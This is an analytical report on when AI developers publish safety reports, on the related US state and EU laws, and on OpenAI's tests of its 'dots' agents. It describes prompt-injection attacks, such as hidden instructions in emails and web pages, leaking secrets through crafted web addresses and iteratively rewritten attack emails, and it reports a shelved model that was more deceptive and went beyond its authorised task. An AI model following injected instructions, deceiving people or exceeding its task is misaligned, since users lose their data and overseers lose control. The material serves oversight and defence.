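Suppose three people run security for a regional hospital and have the same $200 plan. One night they discover a break-in and ask Astra to analyse the malware. OpenAI warned before the launch that the safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately intends and might slow, pause or stop legitimate defensive work. Paying more would get the team a larger allowance but wouldn't exempt it from the safeguards.

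This has already happened to Hugging Face, whose responders were unable to use frontier models during their incident, according to Alex Goller of the security firm Illumio, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI has paused work on its Astra AI model*. Goller said Daybreak Blue fixes this gap, but it does so only for teams that already have approval when an attack begins. The hospital could apply in advance or hire one of the security companies that OpenAI allows to build its cyber models into their own services. A developer could also offer provisional emergency access, limited to tasks such as reading logs and analysing malware, and complete the full check within a few days.

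## Whether a paid preview calls for a safety report

A developer that limits early access, by price or by vetting, has to decide whether to publish its safety report when the first users get the product or wait until more people do. OpenAI waited when it launched deep research, its web research agent, in February 2025, and the dispute that followed included most of the arguments on both sides.

### Deep research, February 2025

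OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) announced the agent's release to Pro subscribers on 2 February. They paid $200 a month for up to 100 queries, each taking 5 to 30 minutes. OpenAI warned that deep research could make up facts and had trouble telling authoritative information from rumours, but published no safety test results at launch. Axios' *OpenAI gives ChatGPT new web research skills* (2025) reported that Plus subscribers would get access within about a month, "if all safety checks continue to meet our release standards."

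Two days earlier, OpenAI had released a smaller model, o3-mini, with a safety report called a system card. Deep research had no such report, even though it was the stronger system. It ran on an early version of the full o3, which outsiders had not yet been able to use. With a browser and a coding tool, it answered 26.6 percent of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, while o3-mini answered 13.0 percent at its highest setting.

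In a paragraph added to its announcement on 3 February, OpenAI said it had carried out safety tests and governance reviews and had rated the model Medium risk under its Preparedness Framework. It promised a system card "when we widen access to Plus users." Two days later it opened deep research to Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland, but still had not published the card.

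On 25 February, 23 days after the initial launch, Plus subscribers got access and OpenAI published the system card. eWeek reported that the Team, Enterprise and Edu plans also got access that day.

### What OpenAI had tested

OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) reports that before the Pro launch, the company ran its usual safety and capability tests, strengthened privacy protections and trained the model to resist malicious instructions on web pages. OpenAI also learned from this testing how to improve its methods, so it used the weeks before the wider release for "further human probing and automated testing for select risks."

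The card includes results for five kinds of prompt injection, such as an attempt to make the agent recommend a certain website. Without the added protections, text attacks succeeded 1.5 to 4.0 percent of the time, and multimodal attacks, which also use images, 5.4 to 18.5 percent. With the protections, no attacks succeeded in eight of the ten tests, and one succeeded in each of the other two. The tests were fairly small. By the rule of three, zero successes in about 200 text attacks is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.5 percent, and zero in 32 multimodal attacks with a rate of up to about 9 percent.

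OpenAI also stopped the agent from constructing its own web addresses. Otherwise, an attacker could have made the agent put a secret, such as a software access key, into an address and leak the secret by visiting the page.

A Pro subscriber could have used this information on 2 February to decide whether to upload a confidential file, since deep research could read the file and search the open web in the same task. But the results are undated, and OpenAI may not have had all of them by then.

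The card also warned that several biology tests indicated OpenAI's models were "on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats". Willison (2025), in *Deep research System Card*, called this "slightly unsettling". Reaching that capability would have moved the models from Medium to High, and OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to deploy only models rated Medium or lower after safeguards. Deep research was also the first model that OpenAI had rated Medium for cybersecurity. The one-word rating of 3 February was accurate but did not reveal either fact.

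### Did OpenAI exempt Pro launches?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, asked OpenAI why there was no card. He reported in *We're in Deep Research* (2025) that the company tests a model before even a limited release, but does not consider itself obliged to share safety information when only Pro subscribers can use the model. In its view, that obligation begins once Plus users, free users or API customers have access.

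OpenAI's statement of 3 February supports part of this. In it, OpenAI tied the card to Plus access but mentioned no obligation and set no general rule for Pro launches. Mowshowitz received the same text as a formal statement. A source he did not name also confirmed to him that the card would come before wider access and that this was how OpenAI understood its obligations. His account is plausible, but it is the only evidence for the rule.

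OpenAI did not follow such a rule consistently. On 23 January 2025, ten days before it launched deep research, it released Operator to Pro subscribers only and published a system card the same day. It may not have finished the deep research card in time. Mowshowitz had the impression that OpenAI had rushed the launch to answer R1, a strong model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but he stressed that nobody had confirmed this.

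### Few users, finished tests and a changing product

One can defend the delay by arguing that the preview had few users, OpenAI had already done the tests, and the product was still changing.

The small audience limited ordinary mistakes but did little to prevent misuse. Mowshowitz pointed out that anyone could pay the $200, perhaps through a VPN from an excluded country, and open several accounts to get more queries. He thought the difference between the chat window and the API mattered more, presumably because a program can send far more queries than a person can type. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, agreed that learning from early releases was valuable, but said this "doesn't mean 'anything goes as long as it's 200/month'".

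Early publication can be practical even when the audience is small. Anthropic published its unflattering attack success rates on the first day of the 1,000-person Claude in Chrome pilot.

If the tests were complete, the first subscribers had the same safeguards with or without a published card. But nobody outside OpenAI could tell what "rigorous safety testing" had involved. Brundage asked whether the company had run automated tests without red-teaming, and whether it would withdraw the agent if further tests produced a High rating. The card later confirmed that outside red-teamers had attacked deep research. One of them had used it to find the communication channels of a group known for promoting violence.

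Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes in the tests. OpenAI discovered that its 13 percent figure for how often deep research made up facts about people was too high, because some of the reference answers were out of date. It would be more dangerous to miss an error that made the product look better than it was.

The third argument is stronger. A preview changes quickly, so a long report can be out of date within weeks, and writing it takes time from people who could be testing. But OpenAI already revises its system cards after publication. It updated the GPT-5.5 card after a day, to add safeguards for the API, and part of the GPT-5.4 Thinking card after seven weeks. A first version marked with its date and corrected later would work for a preview too.

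OpenAI could therefore reasonably delay the full report, but not the main results. It took only a day to add its paragraph of 3 February, which could have included the ratings for all four risk categories, the warning about biology and whatever attack success rates the company had. Subscribers were exposed to prompt injection from their first query. If the biology warning was worth publishing, OpenAI should have published it before a determined stranger could buy access.

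### GPT-5.4 Pro and the missing results

A safety report can also be on time but leave out the most powerful way of running the model. OpenAI offers a Pro setting for its main models, but in ChatGPT only on more expensive plans. The setting uses extra computing power on each question by working in parallel, probably making several attempts and choosing the best.

On 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro. The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), published that day, presents only the Thinking model. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), a forum post by Parv Mahajan and a co-author, argued that OpenAI had published no safety evaluations for Pro. ("SOTA" means state of the art.) The post called Pro probably the best model in the world for many tasks relevant to catastrophic risk, including biological research and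 running cyberattacks.

The two had come across the problem by accident. They meant to run LAB-Bench, a set of biology research tasks, on the earlier GPT-5.2 Thinking, but ran it on GPT-5.2 Pro instead and spent $6,000. Pro scored much higher than the ordinary version. When they looked for official figures for comparison, they found that GPT-5.2 Pro had no system card of its own either.

The evidence on GPT-5.4 Pro is weaker. The model beat Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on four of five benchmarks, one of them by only 0.1 points. Without GPT-5.4 Thinking in the comparison, we can't tell how much the Pro setting adds, and none of the five benchmarks measures hacking or dangerous biology. The price does suggest that OpenAI considers the difference large. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.4 Thinking challenge Google’s Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* lists Pro in the API at $30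 per million tokens (pieces of words) of input and $180 per million of output, 12 times the price of GPT-5.4.

Mahajan and a co-author thought it "highly unlikely" that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, mainly because OpenAI runs it on its own servers behind filters. They were more worried about the precedent, and about researchers underestimating what the best systems could do.

Replies to the post pointed out that Pro probably uses the same trained model as Thinking, with extra software around it. The practice was also older than the post had claimed. In 2025 OpenAI had referred users of o3-pro to the system card for o3 because both used the same underlying model. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) called the ordinary model's results "strong proxies" for the Pro setting, and OpenAI did not rerun its safety evaluations in that setting.

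The authors corrected the post and conceded that "system" would be better than "model" in their title. They kept their main recommendation, that a team of one to three people should run a standard set of tests on every major model released without a substantial card. The replies quoted two earlier complaints about o3-pro. Brundage had argued that a system card should cover more than the model, and that if OpenAI thought a full reassessment wasn't worth the effort, it should say so. Mowshowitz had wanted o3-pro's results in the charts, since they would presumably differ from o3's.

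### GPT-5.5 Pro and when a proxy is good enough

Seven weeks later, OpenAI was more explicit in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). The company again treated the ordinary model's safety results as strong proxies for Pro, but tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards needed.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge relevant to making biological weapons (expert baseline 80%) | Below 80% | 81.67% |
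| General biochemistry | 32.32% | 39.26% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws in web applications | Slightly above earlier models | Slightly above earlier models |
| Professional hacking puzzles | Close to the maximum | Not tested |

In biochemistry, Pro scored 8.29 points higher than GPT-5.4 Thinking, about six times GPT-5.5's gain of 1.35. Both gains were far below the 30-point threshold OpenAI had set in advance for further investigation. In the hands-on knowledge test, Pro narrowly passed the expert baseline that GPT-5.5 had missed. This did not change the level of protection, because OpenAI already treated GPT-5.5 as High for biology and chemistry.

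The effect of parallel attempts depends on how well the system can choose between them. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30 percent of its attempts. If it makes eight independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer, it succeeds 94 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.94. If it picks one at random, it still succeeds 30 percent of the time. Real attempts tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller.

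The same applies to forbidden requests. A model that gives a harmful answer in 2 percent of its attempts has about a 15 percent chance of giving at least one in eight attempts. The user might never see it if the system selects refusals over other answers, but a system that selects the most complete answer could show users harmful answers more often. Results for the ordinary model don't show which of these happens.

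The ordinary model is a reasonable proxy for Pro if it is far below a danger threshold, or if it has already passed the threshold and Pro has the same safeguards. It is a poor proxy if it is just below a threshold, because a small gain could change the rating. OpenAI seems to have reasoned this way with GPT-5. It measured the Pro setting separately in biology because the ordinary model was near the High level.

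The amount of computing power used in the original test also matters. To check whether GPT-5.5 had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, OpenAI had it search widely used software for flaws for days, along many parallel lines of investigation. This is closer to how Pro works than a single attempt at a puzzle, so the result is a better proxy for Pro. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.5's hacking performance kept improving up to the institute's limits of 50 million tokens per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. A test with less computing power would have underestimated GPT-5.5, and probably Pro as well.

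OpenAI had a good reason to skip the hacking puzzles for Pro, because the ordinary model already scores close to the maximum on them, which leaves little room to measure improvement. It also explained the omission in the card. Without such an explanation, the people paying most for a model can't tell whether the published results apply to the version they use.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and practice in 2026

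In 2025, Google and xAI were also late in publishing safety reports. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March as an "experimental" model, at first to developers and paying subscribers and within days to free users. It said it had tested the model and would publish a model card at general availability. It published a first card on 16 April, before general availability but 22 days after the first outside use. The lag was almost the same as for deep research, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had a much larger audience, so Google could not justify the delay by saying that few people were using the model.

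xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 to paying users, with the strongest version on a plan costing $300 a month. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the company for publishing no report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results. The model card is dated 20 August, 42 days after the launch, by which time free users also had access to Grok 4.

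Reports for the main models have since come sooner. OpenAI published the cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6.2 on the day it released each model, although its help pages called GPT-6.2 a preview. Google had a model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro by March 2026, while that model was still a preview. Preview status therefore no longer seems to rule out a report at either company. Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Opus 4.6 by the same month.

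### What the developers promised

Developers have made several voluntary promises about safety reports, but few of them mention a date.

| Promise | Wording that bears on timing | Deadline for a public report |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope" | None stated |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Assess risks "including before deploying that model or system" and "provide public transparency" about the process | None stated |
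| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Release results "for major deployments" | None stated |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, May 2025 | Publish summaries of capability and safeguards reports "when we deploy a model" | On deployment |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025 | Aim to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated risk to public safety | None stated |

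Mowshowitz thought the deep research launch went strongly against the spirit of the White House and Seoul commitments. He attributed the phrase about "public releases" to both, but it appears only in the White House text. The Seoul text has stronger requirements for testing before deployment than for publishing the results, and it lets companies withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. If OpenAI's account of its tests is accurate, the company met the Seoul requirement to assess the model before deploying it.

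The White House wording is harder to reconcile with the delay. A launch to anyone who pays $200 is public in the ordinary sense, while a pilot for 1,000 people chosen from a waitlist is less clearly so. The commitments cover only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier of mid-2023, and an early version of o3 almost certainly met that threshold. OpenAI could still argue that deep research was a new product and that the model's own release came in April, with a card. But on that reading, a developer could sell access to its strongest model inside an agent for months without owing the public a report.

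OpenAI's phrase "major deployments" is similarly flexible, since the company decides which deployments are major. Anthropic's wording was the clearest about timing, although "deploy" could also refer to any of several stages of access. xAI signed the Seoul commitments but not the White House ones of July 2023, so the stronger promise to publish did not apply to it when it released Grok 4.

A company that breaks one of these promises mainly risks its reputation, unless a law also requires the report. One commenter on the GPT-5.4 Pro post expected companies to release dangerous models if their business seemed threatened, and called legislation "almost certainly the only way" to make them publish safety evaluations.

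## What the law requires before access is given

California's *Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest AI models to publish a report no later than the day they deploy such a model. The European Union has required documents on new models since August 2025, though most of these documents go to regulators and other companies. New York and Illinois will have laws much like California's from 1 January 2027.

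All four laws deal mainly with models. A developer that builds a new agent on a model it has already reported may therefore not have to publish a new report, even if the agent can read a subscriber's email and the model on its own could not.

### California's SB 53

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. It covers "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. If the developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has extra duties.

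The report is due when the developer "deploys" the model, which means letting someone outside the company use it, modify it, copy it or combine it with other software. The definition applies regardless of how many people get access or whether they pay. The only exception is access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The disclosure lag for a covered model must therefore be zero or negative. The report must give basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps it took under its own risk framework. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement.

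SB 53 is much less strict about what the report contains. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that lawmakers left out the testing disclosures in SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch".

"Catastrophic risk" also has a narrow meaning. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. In that incident, the model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A mass attack on agents might reach this level, since stealing just over $100 from each of 10 million subscribers would cause more than $1 billion in losses. It is unclear whether so many small thefts would count as one incident.

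A large developer that fails to publish its report or breaks its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. For comparison, 5,000 subscribers to a $200-a-month plan pay $1 million each month. Smaller frontier developers must also publish the basic facts, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of "deploy" as SB 53 and requires the same transparency report. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

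New York also requires each large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement with a new office in its Department of Financial Services. The statement identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts, but includes nothing about a particular launch. A company without a current statement may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and the office can fine it $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. The office can also consider additional reporting requirements, so the rules could become stricter without a new law.

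The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a similar company filing and sets the same maximum penalties. It adds an annual independent audit for large developers from January 2028. The auditor checks whether the company followed the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

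Lawyers disagree about when Illinois starts to require transparency reports. McDermott Will & Schulte's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, written before the governor signed the bill, gives January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the framework and audit requirements as starting then. The Act takes effect in 2027, and its subsection on transparency reports gives no later date, which favours 2027. However, the risk summaries in the reports must describe assessments made under the company's framework, and Illinois does not require a framework until 2028.

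The disagreement makes little practical difference, because California already requires the same information from the same companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* concludes that the three laws reach practically every major developer in the world, because a major developer is covered if users in any one of the states can access its model.

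### The EU AI Act

Two definitions in the European Commission's online copy of *Article 3* determine when the Act's duties begin. "Making available on the market" means supplying an AI system or model in the EU as part of a commercial activity, for payment or free of charge. "Placing on the market" means doing so for the first time. A launch to a few customers with expensive accounts can therefore meet these definitions, as can a free launch.

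The EU AI Act covers providers wherever they are based. Its rules for general-purpose models apply from the day a provider places a model on the EU market, and they are stricter for models with "systemic risk". PPC Land's *EU publishes final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the usual threshold as 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the American figure. The Commission can also designate other models as having systemic risk.

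Providers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign Code of Practice* reported that Meta had declined to sign the Code. Meta still has to follow the Act.

Under the Code, the developer of a systemic-risk model gives a model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time the developer places the model on the market. The report covers the risk assessment and the safeguards. The developer has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models, not to AI systems.

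Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security* explains that developers keep technical documentation for the EU's AI Office and pass necessary information to companies that build the model into their own products. The public gets a summary of the training data, which gives little indication of whether an agent is safe to connect to a mailbox. A European regulator may therefore know more about a new model than a Californian subscriber does, but a European subscriber may learn more from the report the developer publishes for California than from the training-data summary.

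| Law | Developers covered | What triggers the duty | What the developer must publish or file | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | Those with models above 10²⁶ operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Deploying a new or substantially modified model | Public transparency report, by deployment | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same | Same | Same report; company statement filed with the state | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
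| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same | Same | Same report, start date disputed; company statement; audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
| EU AI Act (model rules since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk | Placing a model on the EU market | Documents mainly for the AI Office and other companies; public summary of training data | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

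### A new model on the most expensive plan

If a developer releases a new frontier model only to subscribers who pay $500 a month, the state laws require a transparency report by the first day, because those subscribers are third parties using the model. The developer could call the launch an evaluation, but it would have trouble showing that evaluation was the primary purpose while selling the model for everyday work. If OpenAI once believed that a launch to Pro subscribers created no duty to share safety information, it could not rely on that belief under SB 53.

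If the plan is on sale in the EU, the developer's duties begin when it first supplies the agent commercially there, whatever the price. If the developer leaves out European subscribers at first, those duties generally start later.

SB 53 would have been harder to apply to deep research, if the law had existed in February 2025 and the model had been large enough. Subscribers could use the early version of o3 only inside the agent, so OpenAI could have argued that it had made a product available, not a model. That argument looks weak, because people plainly used the model when they used the product, but the law's definition of "deploy" does not mention models inside other products.

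The EU rules are clearer on this point. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can place a model on the market by integrating it into an AI system. The law firm Freshfields lists web chatbots and mobile apps among the Commission's examples. The examples come from guidelines that do not bind the courts, but Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that they will guide enforcement.

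SB 53 sets no minimum length for a report, so it is also unclear how little one can contain. A paragraph like the one OpenAI added to its deep research announcement might cover part of the required summary, but it would still have been a day late, and it left out how much outside evaluators were involved.

The laws probably do not require a separate report for a setting like GPT-5.5 Pro if it runs the same trained model. The state thresholds are based on the computing power used in training, and running a model for longer does not change its weights. A developer could therefore comply by reporting on the ordinary setting, even if the expensive one performs better on a dangerous task. This depends partly on what counts as a "substantially modified version". Under SB 53, the developer describes its own criteria for this in its framework, and the state can penalise a large developer for breaking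 them.

### A new agent on an existing model

If a developer has already published a report on a model and then uses that model to launch an agent that reads email and books travel, the state laws require no further report unless the developer has also substantially modified the model. A new harness does not make it a new model. Fine-tuning the model to operate a browser might or might not count as a substantial modification.

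If dots ran on the version of Astra that OpenAI had already reported, SB 53 did not require a separate card for dots, and OpenAI went further than the law by publishing one. The law also would not require a new card when OpenAI connected dots to thousands more plugins. But any new frontier model that OpenAI later added to dots would need its own report.

A company that builds an agent entirely on another company's model usually has no duty under these state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that such companies are not frontier developers under the RAISE Act. The company that builds the agent may know best which accounts it can reach and when it asks for approval, but only the model's developer has to report.

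The European Commission's preliminary view is that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system, so the EU's rules for models and for systems both apply. For a personal assistant, the rules for systems include bans on harmful manipulation and a duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI. Agents for sensitive uses such as hiring could fall under the stricter "high-risk" rules, but the EU has postponed those by up to 16 months. None of these rules requires a public safety report on every new agent.

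Under the model rules, developers of systemic-risk models must consider autonomy and use as an agent when they manage risk, and the Commission can count tool use as a reason to designate a model as a systemic risk. A large increase in what an agent is allowed to do could therefore matter to the AI Office even when the model has not changed.

### A research preview with a waitlist

The American state laws exempt access given for the *primary purpose* of developing or evaluating the model or, in Illinois, researching it. The label "research preview" does not appear in any of these exceptions. Hired red-teamers clearly qualify, and a few selected testers who run set tasks and report their findings most likely do too.

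Whether the exception covers a preview for paying subscribers is disputed. The developer can point to its waitlist, its cap on numbers and its requests for feedback. But subscribers pay for the product and use it for their own tasks, and almost every software company learns from its customers. If feedback alone were enough, a developer could avoid the report indefinitely by continuing to call its product a preview. The exception probably covers a 1,000-person pilot more easily than a launch like GPT-6.2's, which OpenAI called a preview but opened to all Plus and Pro subscribers.

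The exception also has to apply to each group of users. An outside laboratory that gets early access to Astra to measure the model's hacking ability seems to be evaluating it, but a bank that uses the same model to secure its own servers seems to be a customer, even if it passed a strict identity check.

The question would rarely arise for the Claude in Chrome pilot. If Anthropic offers an agent through a waitlist but uses a model it has already released and reported, it has no new model to report.

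The EU has a different exemption for trials. Testing an AI system in real-world conditions does not count as placing it on the market, but only if the provider meets the conditions in Article 57 or 60 of the Act. The Act defines such testing as temporary and calls for participants' informed consent. A subscriber waitlist does not by itself meet these conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A developer could rely on that exclusion for a closed trial, but less easily once it supplies the model to ordinary customers, whether or not they pay.

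Developers can have legal duties even for a model that no customer uses. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot request these summaries. If OpenAI assessed GPT-6.1 Astra for this risk before shelving it, California should have received a summary. Some internal use can also count as placing a model on the EU market, for example when the company needs the model to provide a service to others.

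### Misleading claims about safety

American consumer protection law covers AI agents of any size. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions.

In 2020 the FTC accused Zoom of advertising end-to-end encryption for video meetings while providing weaker protection. Zoom settled and agreed to set up a security programme, but paid no fine. In 2024 the FTC brought a case against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

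Both companies had made claims that the FTC could check. A developer that advertised an agent as immune to prompt injection, when its own tests showed that 1 percent of attacks succeeded, would be taking a similar risk. A vague claim such as "built with safety in mind" is much harder to disprove. Section 5 does not generally require a company to publish its test results, so a developer that promises little and publishes nothing may face less legal risk than one that makes a bold claim.

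SB 53 and its counterparts also ban materially false or misleading statements, but mainly those about catastrophic risk and the developer's own framework. They excuse statements made reasonably and in good faith. Consumer law can cover more ordinary problems, such as an agent leaking a file or buying the wrong ticket. But the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an FTC order.

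### Enforcement so far

California's attorney general has been able to seek penalties under SB 53 since January 2026, but outsiders would see little of the process before a lawsuit. Safety incident reports are exempt from public records requests. Starting in January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary of them, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

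New York and Illinois have not started. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties. Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, notes that the New York and Illinois Acts expressly rule out private lawsuits. Subscribers there could not sue under the new laws over a missing report, though they would keep their rights under other laws.

The European Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, exactly four months before OpenAI opened dots to European subscribers. These powers include requesting information, demanding access to a model and ordering a recall, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

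Late publication is the easiest breach for outsiders to spot, because they can compare the report's date with the date access was first given. They can't easily tell whether the report's summary is accurate. The Illinois auditors will be able to see unredacted documents starting in 2028.

### European law and later launches

Apple and Meta have withheld AI products from the EU and blamed European rules, though neither case involved an agent like dots. In June 2024 Apple said it would delay several AI features in the EU because of uncertainty about the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. A month later, Meta told Axios it would not release a multimodal Llama model there because of the "unpredictable nature" of European regulation. Axios reported that Meta's main concern was data protection law, not the AI Act.

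Google gave no reason for keeping Gemini Spark out of the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. The AI Act explains at most part of this, since the UK and Switzerland are outside the EU and had to wait as well. Both have data protection laws similar to the EU's, which are an obvious concern for an agent that reads people's email. Delaying an agent also does little to postpone the AI Act's model rules if the developer already sells the same model to Europeans in a chatbot.

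## What a safety report on an agent says

OpenAI launched dots on 29 September 2026 and published safety results for them the same day, although California law probably did not require a report on a new agent built on an existing model. The results are in an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which had come out with the model 26 days earlier. For deep research, OpenAI published safety results 23 days after launch.

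The launch came a day after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, as CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026) reported. That model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised task. Dots initially ran on the older GPT-6 Astra, and many of the tests in the appendix are for the same two faults.

### What carries over from the model

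For dangerous capabilities, safety training and jailbreaks, OpenAI mostly refers readers to the results for Astra. Dots keep Astra's ratings of High for biology and chemistry and Critical for cybersecurity. This is reasonable, because a new harness does not add to the model's knowledge of biology. A dot might achieve more than a chatbot because it can work on a problem for much longer, but the cybersecurity rating is already the highest possible. Keeping Astra's rating is a little harder to justify for biology, where it is below Critical and could still rise.

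OpenAI checked whether its safeguards against hacking still worked in the new product by sending the same requests through the dots harness and the Codex harness. The safeguards blocked 92 percent of requests for exploit development and red-teaming in both. For high-risk hacking, they blocked 87.5 percent in dots and 85 percent in Codex. OpenAI thus measured whether results from one product were a good guide to the other, at least for this kind of misuse.

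Dots also inherit Astra's resistance to prompt injection. In OpenAI's automated tests of instructions hidden in emails, web pages and similar material, the model resisted 99.79 percent of attacks, up from 96.23 percent. The attack success rate fell from about one in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI retired two older tests because recent models nearly always pass them.

### Why dots needed their own tests

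A dot that watches an inbox reads whatever arrives, including malicious emails that a chatbot would read only if the user shared them. A dot may also keep working after the user has changed their mind, and it can carry information from one job into the next.

Some of the protection is built into the agent's design. Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that a dot's background research uses read-only tools, so it cannot send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser during that research. A hidden instruction that the dot reads at this stage can't make it forward a file immediately, but could still lead it to a false conclusion that it acts on later.

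To test whether long jobs make the model behave worse, OpenAI gave Astra a deadline, a clock and a way to wait. The time budgets ranged from four minutes to a year of simulated time. OpenAI ran other tests in the dots harness, in some cases comparing it with Codex.

### Attacks by email

In the first email test, each dot received 500 simulated messages, 334 harmless and 166 attacks. The attacks were meant to make the dot disclose private information, forward mail or divert a payment. OpenAI completed 100 runs, with 16,600 attack emails in total, and counted no successful attacks. In the runs it inspected, dots commonly flagged the suspicious requests, took no risky action and notified or asked the user.

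The attacks came from GPT-Red, OpenAI's program for attacking its own models. GPT-Red had details of the dot's task, its tools and the rules for when it had to ask for confirmation, which is more information than most criminals would have. In a second test, GPT-Red repeatedly rewrote a single email based on how the dot had responded to the previous version. The dot started afresh each time, so it could not use earlier attempts to recognise the attacker. GPT-Red made 2,638 attempts across 100 such chains of rewrites, and none succeeded.

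The independent trials are the 100 runs, not the 16,600 emails, because all the emails in one run went to the same dot, and the first few may have made that dot more likely to resist the rest. By the rule of three, zero successes in 100 runs would still be consistent with up to about 3 percent of dots failing at least once with an inbox like this. Very few people receive 166 skilled attacks among 500 emails, so attacks of this kind should pose a lower risk to an ordinary subscriber.

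A bigger problem is that OpenAI tested Astra with a version of GPT-Red, the method it had already used to train Astra to resist attacks. Good results against a familiar attacker are weaker evidence of how Astra would handle one that uses different methods.

The zeros are also hard to interpret without a baseline. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic also published results without safeguards, which showed that the test attacks could work. OpenAI gives no results on the same emails for an older model or for a dot without its confirmation rules. It also doesn't report how many of the 334 harmless emails the dots wrongly treated as suspicious, which matters because an assistant could pass the test by flagging every invoice, including legitimate ones.

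### The weaknesses OpenAI knew about

OpenAI staff and outside red-teamers also attacked dots, posing as coworkers, marketplace websites and other automated agents in realistic workspaces filled with invented data. Dots resisted attacks that used attachments and hidden instructions, and generally did not send data to outside domains. Several testers tried to collect sensitive data or add outsiders to internal meetings, but every attempt failed.

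The early tests found problems with how dots handled sensitive disclosures and when they asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation rules and repeated some of the scenarios, including ones where the user had told the dot never to ask permission. It reports that the new rules mitigated the problems in the scenarios it tested.

Other vulnerabilities remained when dots went on sale, and OpenAI disclosed that it was still working on them. It judged that "deployment is appropriate given the conditions required to exploit them". The attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive instruction from the user or advanced techniques across several apps. Many were also hard to reproduce.

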